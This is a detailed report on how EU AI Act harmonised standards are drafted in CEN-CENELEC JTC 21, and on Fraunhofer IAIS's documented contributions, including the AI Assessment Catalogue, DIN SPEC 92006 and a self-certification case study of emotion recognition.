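# Fraunhofer IAIS in European and international AI standardisation

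## How AI standards for the EU are written

The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS) is a research institute in Sankt Augustin, Germany. In 2021 it published the AI Assessment Catalogue, an early guideline for developing and testing trustworthy AI applications, and an English edition followed in 2023. People who do such work are useful to standards committees. In DIN's webinar slides *Europäische KI-Normung* (2024), Susanne Kuch of the German accreditation body DAkkS said that the testing industry had hardly any scientifically sound test methods for AI models and also lacked metrics and good reference data.

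The institute stands to gain reach because standards carry legal weight in the EU even though they are voluntary. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, follows the EU's New Legislative Framework, in which the law sets only the essential requirements for a product and standards bodies work out the technical detail. A European standard written for this purpose at the European Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. Manufacturers do not have to follow it, but if they do, market surveillance authorities presume that the product meets the law. According to *AI standardisation*, a page by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), the same presumption helps manufacturers in liability disputes.

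### From Article 9 to the Official Journal

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, critical infrastructure or law enforcement, to run a risk management system. To turn such an article into technical rules, the European Commission sends a formal standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation. The committees may refuse a request, but they accepted this one.

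The Commission issued its request for the AI Act in May 2023 under the number M/593, more than a year before the Act was final, and later had to bring it into line with the adopted text. The new version is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Legally it repeals and replaces the older decision, although CEN and CENELEC count it as an amendment, M/613. The ten subjects stayed the same:

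1. risk management
2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record keeping through logging
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management, including monitoring of products already on the market
10. conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product or organisation meets set requirements

An annex to the order also requires the standards to include, where applicable, methods for verification, validation and testing, and objectively verifiable criteria. Experience with testing AI matters most for this requirement, which is also the hardest to meet if Kuch was right about the state of the science.

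JTC 21, the joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up for AI in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its draft for Article 9 is prEN 18228 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard, "EN" an adopted one). DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the project's entry in the German catalogue, dates the start of work to 9 April 2024. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters finished in December 2025 and sent the text to the Commission before opening it to the public. ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, runs the secretariat of this newsletter on JTC 21's work. DIN lists an English edition of the draft from June 2026 and a German and English one from October.

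The next stage is the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments on a draft and vote on it. Only one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed this stage so far. According to iTeh's *prEN 18286*, the enquiry began on 30 October 2025. When it closed at the end of January, the draft had failed both voting criteria, the number of national members in favour and the share of population they represent. It had also drawn 1,288 comments.

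A draft can continue after a failed enquiry. The project editor, the expert in charge of the text, went through the comments and proposed a resolution for each. Participants who disagreed could file a request for reconsideration, and the committee set aside five days in London in early March 2026 to deal with these requests. This procedure gives the editor a good deal of power, because the editor's proposed resolution stands unless someone contests it.

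Under the normal rules, a draft standard goes to a second ballot, the Formal Vote, before it can be published. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 by CEN and CENELEC to 12 July 2026.

Adoption alone has no legal effect under the Act. The Commission must first assess whether the standard covers the requirements it is meant to cover, and only then cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union. This assessment should rarely bring surprises, since Commission officials have followed the work from inside. Several of them are registered in JTC 21 as "European Counsellors", according to the Commission's public answers on AI standards. They attend plenary, working group and task group meetings but do not draft. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 in 2024, said in the DIN slides that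 the committee would also skip the usual review by consultants and have the responsible Commission department judge the drafts directly.

EN 18286 was cited on 14 October 2026, three months after its adoption. Since then the standard has carried the presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts a provider's compliance has to disprove it. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so an annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act. Following EN 18286 gives a provider no presumption of conformity with Article 9. For that, prEN 18228 must also be adopted and cited.

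### National, European and international committees

Experts can join JTC 21 only by applying through their national standards body. In Germany, they apply through DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, and DKE, its counterpart for electrical and information technologies. The two run a joint committee on AI, NA 043-01-42 GA. As a mirror committee, it forms the German position and sends people to both JTC 21 and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the committee that writes international AI standards.

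The people it sends have one of two jobs. A delegate presents the German position at plenary meetings, two or three times a year. An expert helps to write the text in a working group that meets several times a year, sometimes monthly. According to the DIN slides, experts mostly prepare their contributions at national level beforehand, so the line between personal and national opinion is less sharp than the titles suggest. The difference still matters for any claim about influence, because a delegate can help to win or lose a vote without having shaped the text, and an expert may have written whole clauses without ever speaking for Germany. Membership of the mirror committee alone does not prove that someone has done either. Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, who led JTC 21's work on cybersecurity, quoted the German saying "wer schreibt, der bleibt" (whoever writes, stays) at the same webinar and complained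 that too few Germans were writing.

JTC 21 divides its work among five working groups:

- WG 1, the Strategic Advisory Group, wrote no standards itself as of July 2024. It has since taken on a technical report that explains how the requested standards fit together.
- WG 2, on operational aspects, has risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- WG 3, on engineering aspects, handles data quality, bias, and ways to measure the accuracy of language and image processing.
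- WG 4, on foundational and societal aspects, is home to the trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229.
- WG 5 deals with cybersecurity.

Smaller task groups within these handle most individual projects. Hallensleben counted about 140 experts working directly in JTC 21 in mid-2024, compared with more than 1,000 from 25 countries in the wider effort. A survey by the committee in spring 2025 put the number of eligible participants at 195.

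The German mirror committee is organised differently because it copies the structure of SC 42 and assigns JTC 21's projects to its subcommittees case by case. In the webinar, Peter Deussen of Microsoft, the committee's chairman in July 2024, presented the assignments at that time. Subcommittee AK 2 (foundational standards and conformity) followed all three WG 2 projects, AK 3 followed data quality and bias, AK 4 (trustworthiness) followed the trustworthiness framework, and AK 5 (applications) followed computer vision and cybersecurity. A joint subcommittee on language processing followed the accuracy of language systems. Deussen warned that the list was incomplete and mostly reflected what interested German experts at the time.

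AK 1, the subcommittee for AI quality and test procedures, which are the institute's speciality, was inactive, and AK 2 and AK 4 dealt with its topics instead. A German testing expert would probably have worked in one of those two in that period. Deussen named universities and research institutes among the groups that dominated the discussion, along with civil society organisations, consultancies, and the IT and medical device industries, and appealed to companies from other sectors to join.

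### How international standards enter European ones

Work in SC 42 can reach EU law through European adoption of international standards. The long-standing Vienna agreement between CEN and ISO allows this, and JTC 21 has used or planned three ways of doing it. It can adopt an international text unchanged. It can adopt the text with European modifications, which Hallensleben described in 2024 as an innovative procedure that CEN and CENELEC had approved. It can also develop a document in parallel with SC 42, as it has done with ISO/IEC 24970 on logging, where SC 42 has the lead. Hallensleben wanted to adopt only texts that were finished or nearly so, and to use parallel development sparingly because delays at the international level would also delay the European work.

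The standardisation request allows harmonised standards to build on ISO or IEC texts only if these are compatible with the purpose and approach of the AI Act, including its definitions. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, did not meet this condition, and JTC 21 has put it forward for adoption in Europe, but not as a harmonised standard. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) noted that by September 2024 JTC 21 had also declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO/IEC. A seat in SC 42 is therefore weak evidence of influence on the AI Act unless one can show that the particular text was used in a harmonised standard.

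### Missed deadlines and the state of the work in late 2026

In July 2024 Hallensleben expected drafts by about the end of that year and publication by the end of 2025. That would have given companies about six months to prepare before most of the Act's rules applied in August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended one of 31 August 2025. The Commission had adopted the extension less than ten weeks before the new deadline.

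In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of already active experts was to finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups received them for information and final comments. A draft that succeeded in its enquiry could skip the Formal Vote, and JTC 21 would take up the comments in the next version.

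Both measures give more influence to the people who draft the standards. Experts outside the small group could comment on the six drafts, but only late in the process. Comments made in a successful enquiry may now change only the second edition of a standard, after providers have built their procedures around the first. EN 18286 did not qualify for the shortcut because it had failed its enquiry.

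Lawmakers meanwhile postponed some of the Act's deadlines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the delayed standards as one reason for the change. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

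The table shows the status of each of the ten subjects. It combines the July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, with later steps from the sources above. As of October 2026, the European Parliament briefing still described every requested standard except EN 18286 as under development.

| Subject of the request | Document | Position in late 2026 |
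|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft available; German and English edition from October 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development; JTC 21 had aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1; ISO/IEC 24970 | Both in development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
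| Accuracy and robustness (two subjects) | prEN 18229-2 until early 2026; separate drafts for language and image processing | In development; the number 18229-2 now belongs to transparency |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

In February 2026 the prEN 18229 framework had two parts, one for logging, transparency and human oversight and one for accuracy and robustness. By July, logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part, so "part 2" refers to different subjects depending on the document's date.

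On 7 October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to make European standardisation faster and give smaller companies more say (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness in the work on AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The next fixed date is 28 February 2027, when the standardisation request expires. If the remaining standards have not been delivered by then, the Commission will probably have to extend the request again.

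## What the institute's staff did in standards work

On 22 May 2019, two years before it published a testing catalogue, the institute announced its plan for one at an IT security congress in Bonn, together with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's press release *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog* (2019), the partners wanted concrete quality and security standards that testing organisations could use to assess AI applications. These standards were the catalogue's own criteria, and the institute named no standards body among its partners.

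The project belonged to KI.NRW, a platform that the state of North Rhine-Westphalia set up in late 2018 to promote AI. The institute runs the platform's office and led a consortium of specialists in machine learning, IT security, law and ethics. Dirk Hecker, then the institute's deputy head, said that organisations across Germany recognised and applied the BSI's criteria for information security. A research institute lacks that authority, so the BSI was a valuable partner. The consortium hoped to publish in early 2020 but did not do so until 2021.

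Maximilian Poretschkin, one of the press release's three editors, is named in most of the institute's later work on standards. He is a mathematical physicist and former management consultant who joined Fraunhofer IAIS in 2018, according to *Dr. Maximilian Poretschkin*, a profile by the Lamarr Institute, a German research institute for machine learning.

A cooperation agreement with the BSI linked the institute to formal standards. BSI president Arne Schönbohm and Stefan Wrobel, the head of the institute, signed it shortly before the two organisations' first large joint project was due to start in early 2021. According to B2B Cyber Security's *Safe design of artificial intelligence*, a trade-press report on the signing, the aim was to develop test methods that can serve as a basis for technical standards.

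That first project was ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("certified AI"), in which companies were to define what they needed from test procedures and try them out in pilot tests. Poretschkin led it, according to Researchr's conference profile *Maximilian Poretschkin*, which also credits the project with publishing one of the first assessment catalogues for AI systems. This documents what the partners intended. The papers of DIN and DKE are better evidence of whether standards bodies used any of this work than the institute's announcements are.

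### The German standardisation roadmap

DIN and DKE drew up the *Deutsche Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), a plan of the standards that AI needs, for the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs. More than 570 people in nine groups worked on this second edition during 2022. Both profiles name Poretschkin as head of the testing and certification group, but neither has a date or specifies an edition, so they do not show whether he already led it in 2022.

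The head of the testing group had a say in all six of the roadmap's central recommendations. In 2022 the heads of the nine groups and the coordination group, which had a mandate from the federal government, agreed the final recommendations by consensus in a closed session. None of the six can therefore be credited to one group alone.

The first of DIN and DKE's six recommendations is the closest to the testing group's subject. They called for a horizontal (cross-sector) programme of conformity assessment and certification for trustworthy AI, to be developed, validated and then standardised. They argued that such testing needs reliable quality criteria and reproducible procedures. The other five recommendations concern data infrastructure and data quality, people as part of the system, medical AI that keeps learning, safe AI in mobility, and shared data standards and modelling methods.

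Two years later, DIN published a progress report, *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024). DIN counted 122 individual needs in the roadmap as of 4 December 2024, of which 88 were for standards bodies, 14 for researchers and 9 for lawmakers. It listed only two activities under the certification programme, the AICRIS project and the international draft ISO/IEC 42006. That draft sets rules for the bodies that certify a company's AI management system. It would help auditors examine how a company is run, but it does not provide the reproducible tests of AI systems that DIN and DKE had also called for.

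The roadmap was also meant to recruit experts, and DIN counted 346 newcomers by the same date. Only 85 of them joined standards committees, while the other 261 joined less formal groups, such as user circles, ad hoc groups and the temporary groups that write a DIN SPEC. The institute's best-documented contribution comes from one of these DIN SPEC groups.

### DIN SPEC 92006 on testing tools

A temporary group of named authors writes and approves a DIN SPEC, a German specification that does not need the full consensus a standard requires. DIN SPEC 92006 sets requirements for software for testing AI systems. It addresses need 03-05 in the roadmap, the development of criteria for AI testing tools.

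Five months after the roadmap appeared, the institute published a white paper on the same subject, Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*, dated May 2023. Its authors were Elena Haedecke, Michael Mock, Maximilian Pintz and Poretschkin, all of the institute and the University of Bonn. They described three depths of testing:

- **Level 1** is a check of documentation, for example with the AI Assessment Catalogue.
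- **Level 2** adds technical tests by qualified examiners, who will usually need software tools.
- **Level 3** adds a formal argument that the developers have dealt with all the AI risks. Researchers had not yet established how to do this for every kind of model.

The white paper is mostly about level 2. One of its examples is AIBench, a tool that compares AI models over several test runs and checks statistically whether the differences are real. Another, RuleCreator, searches tables of data for simple if-then rules that describe when a system fails, for example that a speech recogniser fails when the speaker is a man with a particular regional accent. Because testers use many separate tools, their results are hard to compare. Haedecke and colleagues therefore proposed a shared software framework with fixed interfaces. It would store versions of the models, data and tools so that another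 examiner could repeat a test under the same conditions.

They ended by asking policymakers and standards bodies for standards that set criteria and requirements for testing AI, standards that make testing tools work together, and approval criteria for the tools themselves. The last request followed from the AI Act, because if a test helps decide whether a high-risk system may go on the market, someone should check the tool that produced the result. The institute also had its own interest in this, since it was developing such tools and a platform to offer them on.

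Work on the specification began on 5 April 2024, according to DIN's project page, *Artificial Intelligence*. It covers tools that evaluate robustness, cybersecurity, reliability, discrimination and other properties of an AI system or its components. It excludes tools that check an AI system's documentation, and it does not apply to the testing of systems relevant to health and safety at work. In the white paper's terms, the specification belongs to level 2 and the catalogue serves level 1, so the specification is not evidence that the catalogue itself became a standard.

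The contents list, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has nine headings for specific requirements:

1. the intended function fulfils the objective
2. correctness
3. protection against alteration and falsification
4. protection against loss
5. use only by authorised persons
6. documentation
7. traceability
8. reproducibility
9. reliability

Three recommendations follow, covering automation, adapting a tool by configuration, and interoperability. The last chapter introduces "AI testing tool cards", which describe a tool under 13 headings, including what it tests, which data it needs, how much access to the model it requires and which dimensions of trustworthiness it covers. An examiner could use the cards to compare tools before choosing one.

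The specification partly overlaps with what the institute had asked for. Reproducible and traceable tests were a main concern of the white paper, and both qualities are now requirements. An approval scheme for tools could build on the nine requirements, although the specification does not create one. The institute had wanted standards for interoperability, but the specification only recommends it. The overlap does not prove who proposed what. Any group writing rules for testing software would probably include correctness, documentation and reproducibility, and the roadmap had identified the need before the white paper came out.

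The list of authors is firmer evidence. DIN published the specification, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kaharova, Komenda et al., 2026), in February 2026, and its entry in the publication database of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) has 25 names, including Poretschkin's. As a named author he had a part in writing and approving the text, but the size of that part is unknown because the list does not show who wrote which clauses. Daniel Becker and Fabian Malms come directly before him in the list, which is not alphabetical and may be grouped by employer. But the entry gives no affiliations, so it does not establish that either of them wrote for the institute.

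The specification has no legal effect under the AI Act, but it could still matter to European work through the people involved. One connection is Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, who led JTC 21's work on cybersecurity and is one of the specification's 25 authors. She could have taken ideas from one group to the other, but her membership in both does not show that she did.

### Seats in JTC 21 and SC 42

There is much less evidence of the staff's work on European and international committees. The Lamarr Institute describes Poretschkin as "involved in the development of various standards" for trustworthy AI, without naming a standard, a committee or a role. That description may partly refer to his work on DIN SPEC 92006. Researchr describes ZERTIFIZIERTE KI, also in general terms, as developing testing principles, tools and standards.

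Neither profile lists a seat, an editorship or a working-group role for him in JTC 21 or SC 42. He may well have had one, since his record makes him an obvious candidate for the German mirror committee. But this evidence is not enough to attribute any draft from either committee to him or to the institute.

His current post is also uncertain. One profile describes him as leading a team called "AI assurance and certification", while the other lists him as "Head of Safe AI and AI-Certification". These could be two names for the same job or jobs he held at different times, and without dates it is unclear which is more recent.

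Other staff have taken part in discussions related to standards without writing any. On 29 November 2024 Pintz, who co-wrote the white paper, spoke at a Berlin workshop about platforms that automate AI testing. The slides, DKE's *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung* (2024), list him as a speaker for the institute. MISSION KI, a national AI initiative, hosted the workshop with a group on AI testing from DIN and DKE's initiative for digital standards.

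The group wanted to write machine-readable standards, so that a testing platform could take a requirement directly from the standard, run the matching test and compare the result with the required value. Philipp Heß of MISSION KI pointed out that this works only if the requirements are unambiguous and measurable. The subject of Pintz's twenty-minute talk fitted the plan closely, and the group invited participants to help develop standards for AI testing, but giving the talk did not amount to a committee role.

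### Why committee roles are hard to check

CEN and CENELEC do not publish who sits in JTC 21. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and for the agendas and minutes of WG 2, the working group responsible for the risk management standard. The Commission answered in August that it had no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

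By then the organisation had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that the public should know who writes harmonised standards, because they are part of EU law, and that large technology companies dominated the work. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked to inspect a list of the names and affiliations of JTC 21's members.

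The European Commission explained in its reply why outsiders have such difficulty. The committee keeps its documents on a platform that only a limited number of Commission officials can access. The only affiliation the platform shows for an expert is the national standards body that appointed them, so a researcher from the institute would appear as a German appointee, with no mention of Fraunhofer. CEN and CENELEC also keep working documents within the participating bodies, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other's identity and employer.

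The Commission had no official statistics on the range of experts and referred to the committee's spring 2025 survey. Civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This partly answers the charge that industry dominates, although a head count does not measure who writes the most text. The survey cannot be used to trace a particular institute, because the Commission gave only this combined figure and the full results are on the closed platform.

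The Commission disclosed that Small Business Standards, an association that represents smaller companies in standardisation, holds the convenorship of WG 2, a central role in the work. No comparable role is documented for the institute.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules of its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused, saying that such a rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and much of the technical knowledge with them. This is a reasonable objection to banning conflicts of interest, but a weaker one to publishing a list of names. The Commission said only that someone would first have to assess how publishing the names would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

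Its legal argument rests on a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. In the Commission's view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and drafts, minutes and experts' contributions never become part of it. Anjinho was not satisfied, and in April 2026 she wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what the Commission could legally require of the standards bodies.

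The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made suggestions, which she publicised two days later. CEN, CENELEC, ISO and IEC are private organisations outside her remit, so any change in JTC 21 depends on what the Commission does next, and SC 42 is not affected.

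The institute would not have to wait for that. The code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about others, and the copyright policy lets experts keep using their own contributions if this does not harm the joint work. A list of its staff's committee roles, with dates and document numbers, would answer most of the open questions.

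## The AI Assessment Catalogue beside the European drafts

Since JTC 21 does not publish who writes its standards, the other way to look for the institute's influence is to compare texts. The AI Assessment Catalogue is public and runs to more than 160 pages. Its English edition, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), is written for both developers and the assessors who examine their work. The European drafts are harder to compare because standards bodies sell them and give away only abstracts, contents lists and, for some, the opening pages. DIN charges at least €173.40 for prEN 18228, the draft on risk management.

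### How an assessment works

An assessment starts with the AI profile, a short description for an outside assessor. The developer explains what the application does, what data it takes in, how much people supervise it, where it should not be used and whether it keeps learning in operation. The assessor also needs to know where the application ends. In a car that detects pedestrians, software that checks the detector's outputs for consistency is part of the application, but route planning is not.

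The next step is to rate how much protection the application needs, as low, medium or high, in each of six dimensions: reliability, transparency, fairness, data protection, safety and security, and autonomy and control. The rating depends on the damage a malfunction could do. Poretschkin and colleagues took this step from IT-Grundschutz, the BSI's method for information security. For fairness, a system that grants visas or loans is rated high, speech recognition medium, and the prediction of machine failures low. Assessors skip any dimension rated low. Reliability can never be rated low, because if errors did not matter at all, a program producing random outputs would do just as well.

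Each dimension has between two and five risk areas, 19 in total. Reliability, for example, covers performance on normal inputs, robustness to disturbed ones, inputs the model was never meant to handle, estimates of uncertainty, and changes over time. In every risk area the assessment goes through the same steps:

1. **Risks and objectives.** The assessor identifies the risks that matter for this application and defines how much remaining risk is acceptable.
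2. **Criteria.** The objectives become testable criteria, with numbers where possible.
3. **Measures.** The developer documents what has been done about the data, the AI component (the model with its pre- and post-processing), the software around it, and its operation. Each measure has a tag for the evidence it needs: "Do" for documentation, "Te" for a test report or "Pr" for a description of a process.
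4. **Overall assessment.** The assessor judges whether the measures meet the criteria and records any gaps.

An assessor may accept a gap if it is reasonably small and the developer can plausibly show that a trade-off between dimensions makes it unavoidable. The assessor first weighs the gaps in each dimension against that dimension's protection rating, then compares all the dimensions, because improving one can harm another. For instance, publishing more about a model makes it more transparent but also helps attackers.

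The catalogue has no pass marks. Poretschkin and colleagues wanted it to suit every kind of application, and any fixed minimum would be too low for some and too strict for others. Whoever sets the criteria must therefore choose the metrics and target ranges and justify them.

### The catalogue applied to emotion recognition

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, used the catalogue on a system that recognises emotions in faces, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. The system classifies faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise. It is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records the viewer and the plot of a film changes with the viewer's expression.

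In earlier work the researchers had found that the system fell short of the catalogue's requirements, but they could not repair it because nobody maintained the software any more. This time they rebuilt the model to behave as much like the original as possible, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. They rated fairness, reliability and other dimensions as medium. The catalogue would have required an assessment of all of these, but the researchers only had time to assess fairness and reliability.

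The rebuilt model classified 53.88% of its validation images correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Its confidence in its answers was only about 27%. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly it spread its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four classes. The model was therefore giving all four emotions almost the same probability, which could not be seen from the accuracy figure alone. Nobody could assess fairness, because there was no information on the gender, race or age of the people in the images.

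The researchers replaced the model with a much larger one and added a third dataset. They labelled the images by gender, race and age, and created altered copies that imitated poor lighting, blur and head coverings.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | about 1,700 | over 300,000 |
| Images before alteration | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% (validation) | 68.19% (test) |
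| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The gain of 14 percentage points in accuracy is partly due to a change in the data, as the later dataset had an additional source and only half as many calm faces. The rise in confidence is also a mixed result. A model's confidence should match how often it is right. The old model's confidence was far too low, but if the new model's 78.7% is an average over all test images, it is about ten points too high. The catalogue has a risk area for unrealistic estimates of uncertainty, but the researchers treated the higher confidence as a success.

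The researchers concluded that the new system met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions. Overall accuracy was above their 60% minimum, which the paper does not justify. The system was right for 69.78% of female and 66.22% of male faces, and the largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 points, which they considered acceptable. But accuracy was below the minimum for people aged 70 and over (45.61%) and on blurred images (54.89%). The researchers accepted the result for older people because they had found no more training data and the installation was not mainly for that age group. They wrote that other uses would require a solution before certification.

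The main weakness of self-certification here is that the same three people built the system, chose the dimensions, set the pass mark and decided which exceptions to allow. An independent assessor could have failed the system on fairness using the same measurements. Because the researchers assessed only two dimensions, they also could not carry out the catalogue's final step, the comparison across all the relevant dimensions.

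Autischer and colleagues did not claim that the result had legal force. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it does not replace the conformity assessment the AI Act requires. A provider would also need a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale, and would have to check that the use is legal, since the Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The researchers still found the catalogue valuable during development, because using it led them to look for problems that they then fixed.

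### Risk management in prEN 18228

The European draft on risk management covers a narrower range of harm than the catalogue. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and counts damage to property or the environment only if it can affect one of these. It expressly excludes risks that an organisation itself faces, whereas assessors using the catalogue also consider a company's financial losses and reputation, and one of the catalogue's risk areas covers the protection of trade secrets. The draft's opening pages are free to read in the Slovenian standards institute's edition.

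The draft defines risk by the probability of harm and its severity. The catalogue's protection rating depends only on the possible damage, and its later risk analysis considers damage and threats without a separate estimate of probability. A severe but very unlikely failure could therefore weigh more heavily under the catalogue than under the draft.

The order of work also differs. Under the draft, a provider starts with the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, looks for hazards, and traces how each could lead to a hazardous situation and then to harm. The provider then estimates, evaluates and controls the risks, with testing covered in a separate clause. Finally, the provider judges the remaining risk of the system as a whole and keeps collecting information after the product is on the market. The draft also has clauses on management duties and staff competence, whereas the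 catalogue mainly concerns the product.

According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, the draft ranks risk controls in a fixed order, with safe design first, protective measures second, and information and training for users last. The catalogue groups measures by the part of the system they affect and does not rank the groups.

Providers must keep their evidence in a risk management file, which includes a written test plan. The evidence can come from observation, measurement, testing or other means, which leaves about as much freedom as the catalogue's three tags. An earlier version of the draft was more specific about fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the enquiry text of a related standard, reproduced that version's definition of "verification". A note to the definition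 listed consultation with people who might be affected, tests in real-world conditions, independent expert review and consultation with the bodies that protect fundamental rights. By May 2026 the draft's definition no longer included this list, although a separate annex on fundamental rights remained.

The draft and the catalogue agree on thresholds. Providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft does not specify the acceptable levels.

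### The trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229

The framework now has separate parts for accuracy and robustness, in addition to logging, transparency and human oversight. DIN dates the start of work on both part 4 (accuracy) and part 5 (robustness) to 4 August 2026. The table matches the catalogue's dimensions with the European drafts closest to them in subject.

| Catalogue dimension | Risk areas | Closest European draft |
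|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 2 | prEN 18283 (bias) and prEN 18284 (datasets) |
| Autonomy and control | 2 | prEN 18229-3 (human oversight) |
| Transparency | 4 | prEN 18229-2 (transparency) and prEN 18229-1 (logging) |
| Reliability | 5 | prEN 18229-4 (accuracy) and prEN 18229-5 (robustness) |
| Safety and security | 3 | prEN 18282 (cybersecurity) and prEN 18228 (risk management) |
| Data protection | 3 | None of its own |

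Part 1 allows the most detailed comparison, because the free sample of its enquiry text, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, includes the first requirements. A system must automatically record events throughout its life, such as changes in its inputs, accuracy or security status. The provider bases the logs' level of detail on the hazardous situations found under prEN 18228. If a possible harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The catalogue's nearest equivalent is a risk area called auditability, which covers poor documentation of a system's development and operation. The idea is similar, but the draft contains binding rules and uses prEN 18228's concept of risk.

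Only an abstract of part 2 is public. DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, still uses the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but lists the contents as terminology, requirements and guidance on transparency. It gives January 2027 as the date for the German edition of the draft. It is not yet possible to tell whether part 2's requirements resemble the catalogue's, which distinguish between transparency for users and for experts.

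The contents list of part 3, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is more informative. It lists clauses on reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously, and on functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output. Providers also have to test for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. The catalogue covers these topics with a question about how to divide tasks between people and the application.

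The parts on accuracy and robustness would be the most interesting to compare, because they correspond to reliability, the catalogue's largest dimension, and to the institute's expertise in measurement. Neither has a public text yet.

### Evidence that the catalogue influenced the drafts

In the foreword, Andreas Pinkwart, a former economics minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, called the catalogue a national and international benchmark for AI standardisation "made in Germany". There are several ways to check whether the European drafts support his claim.

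Citations of the catalogue in the European drafts would be the simplest proof of influence. The definitions in the free sample of prEN 18228 come from the AI Act and from ISO, IEC and IEEE documents, not from the catalogue. This is weak evidence against influence, because committees usually take definitions from laws and other standards. A bibliography is more likely to mention a research institute's guideline, but the bibliographies of prEN 18228 and of parts 1 and 3 of the framework are only in the paid versions.

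**The origin of prEN 18228** suggests sources other than the catalogue. The British standards body BSI (not the German security authority with the same abbreviation) published the original proposal. The plan was to compare Article 9 with existing and upcoming standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, and to write text for whatever was missing. The finished draft also draws heavily on ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Its main clauses follow almost the same order, and it takes its definition of a risk management file from that standard.

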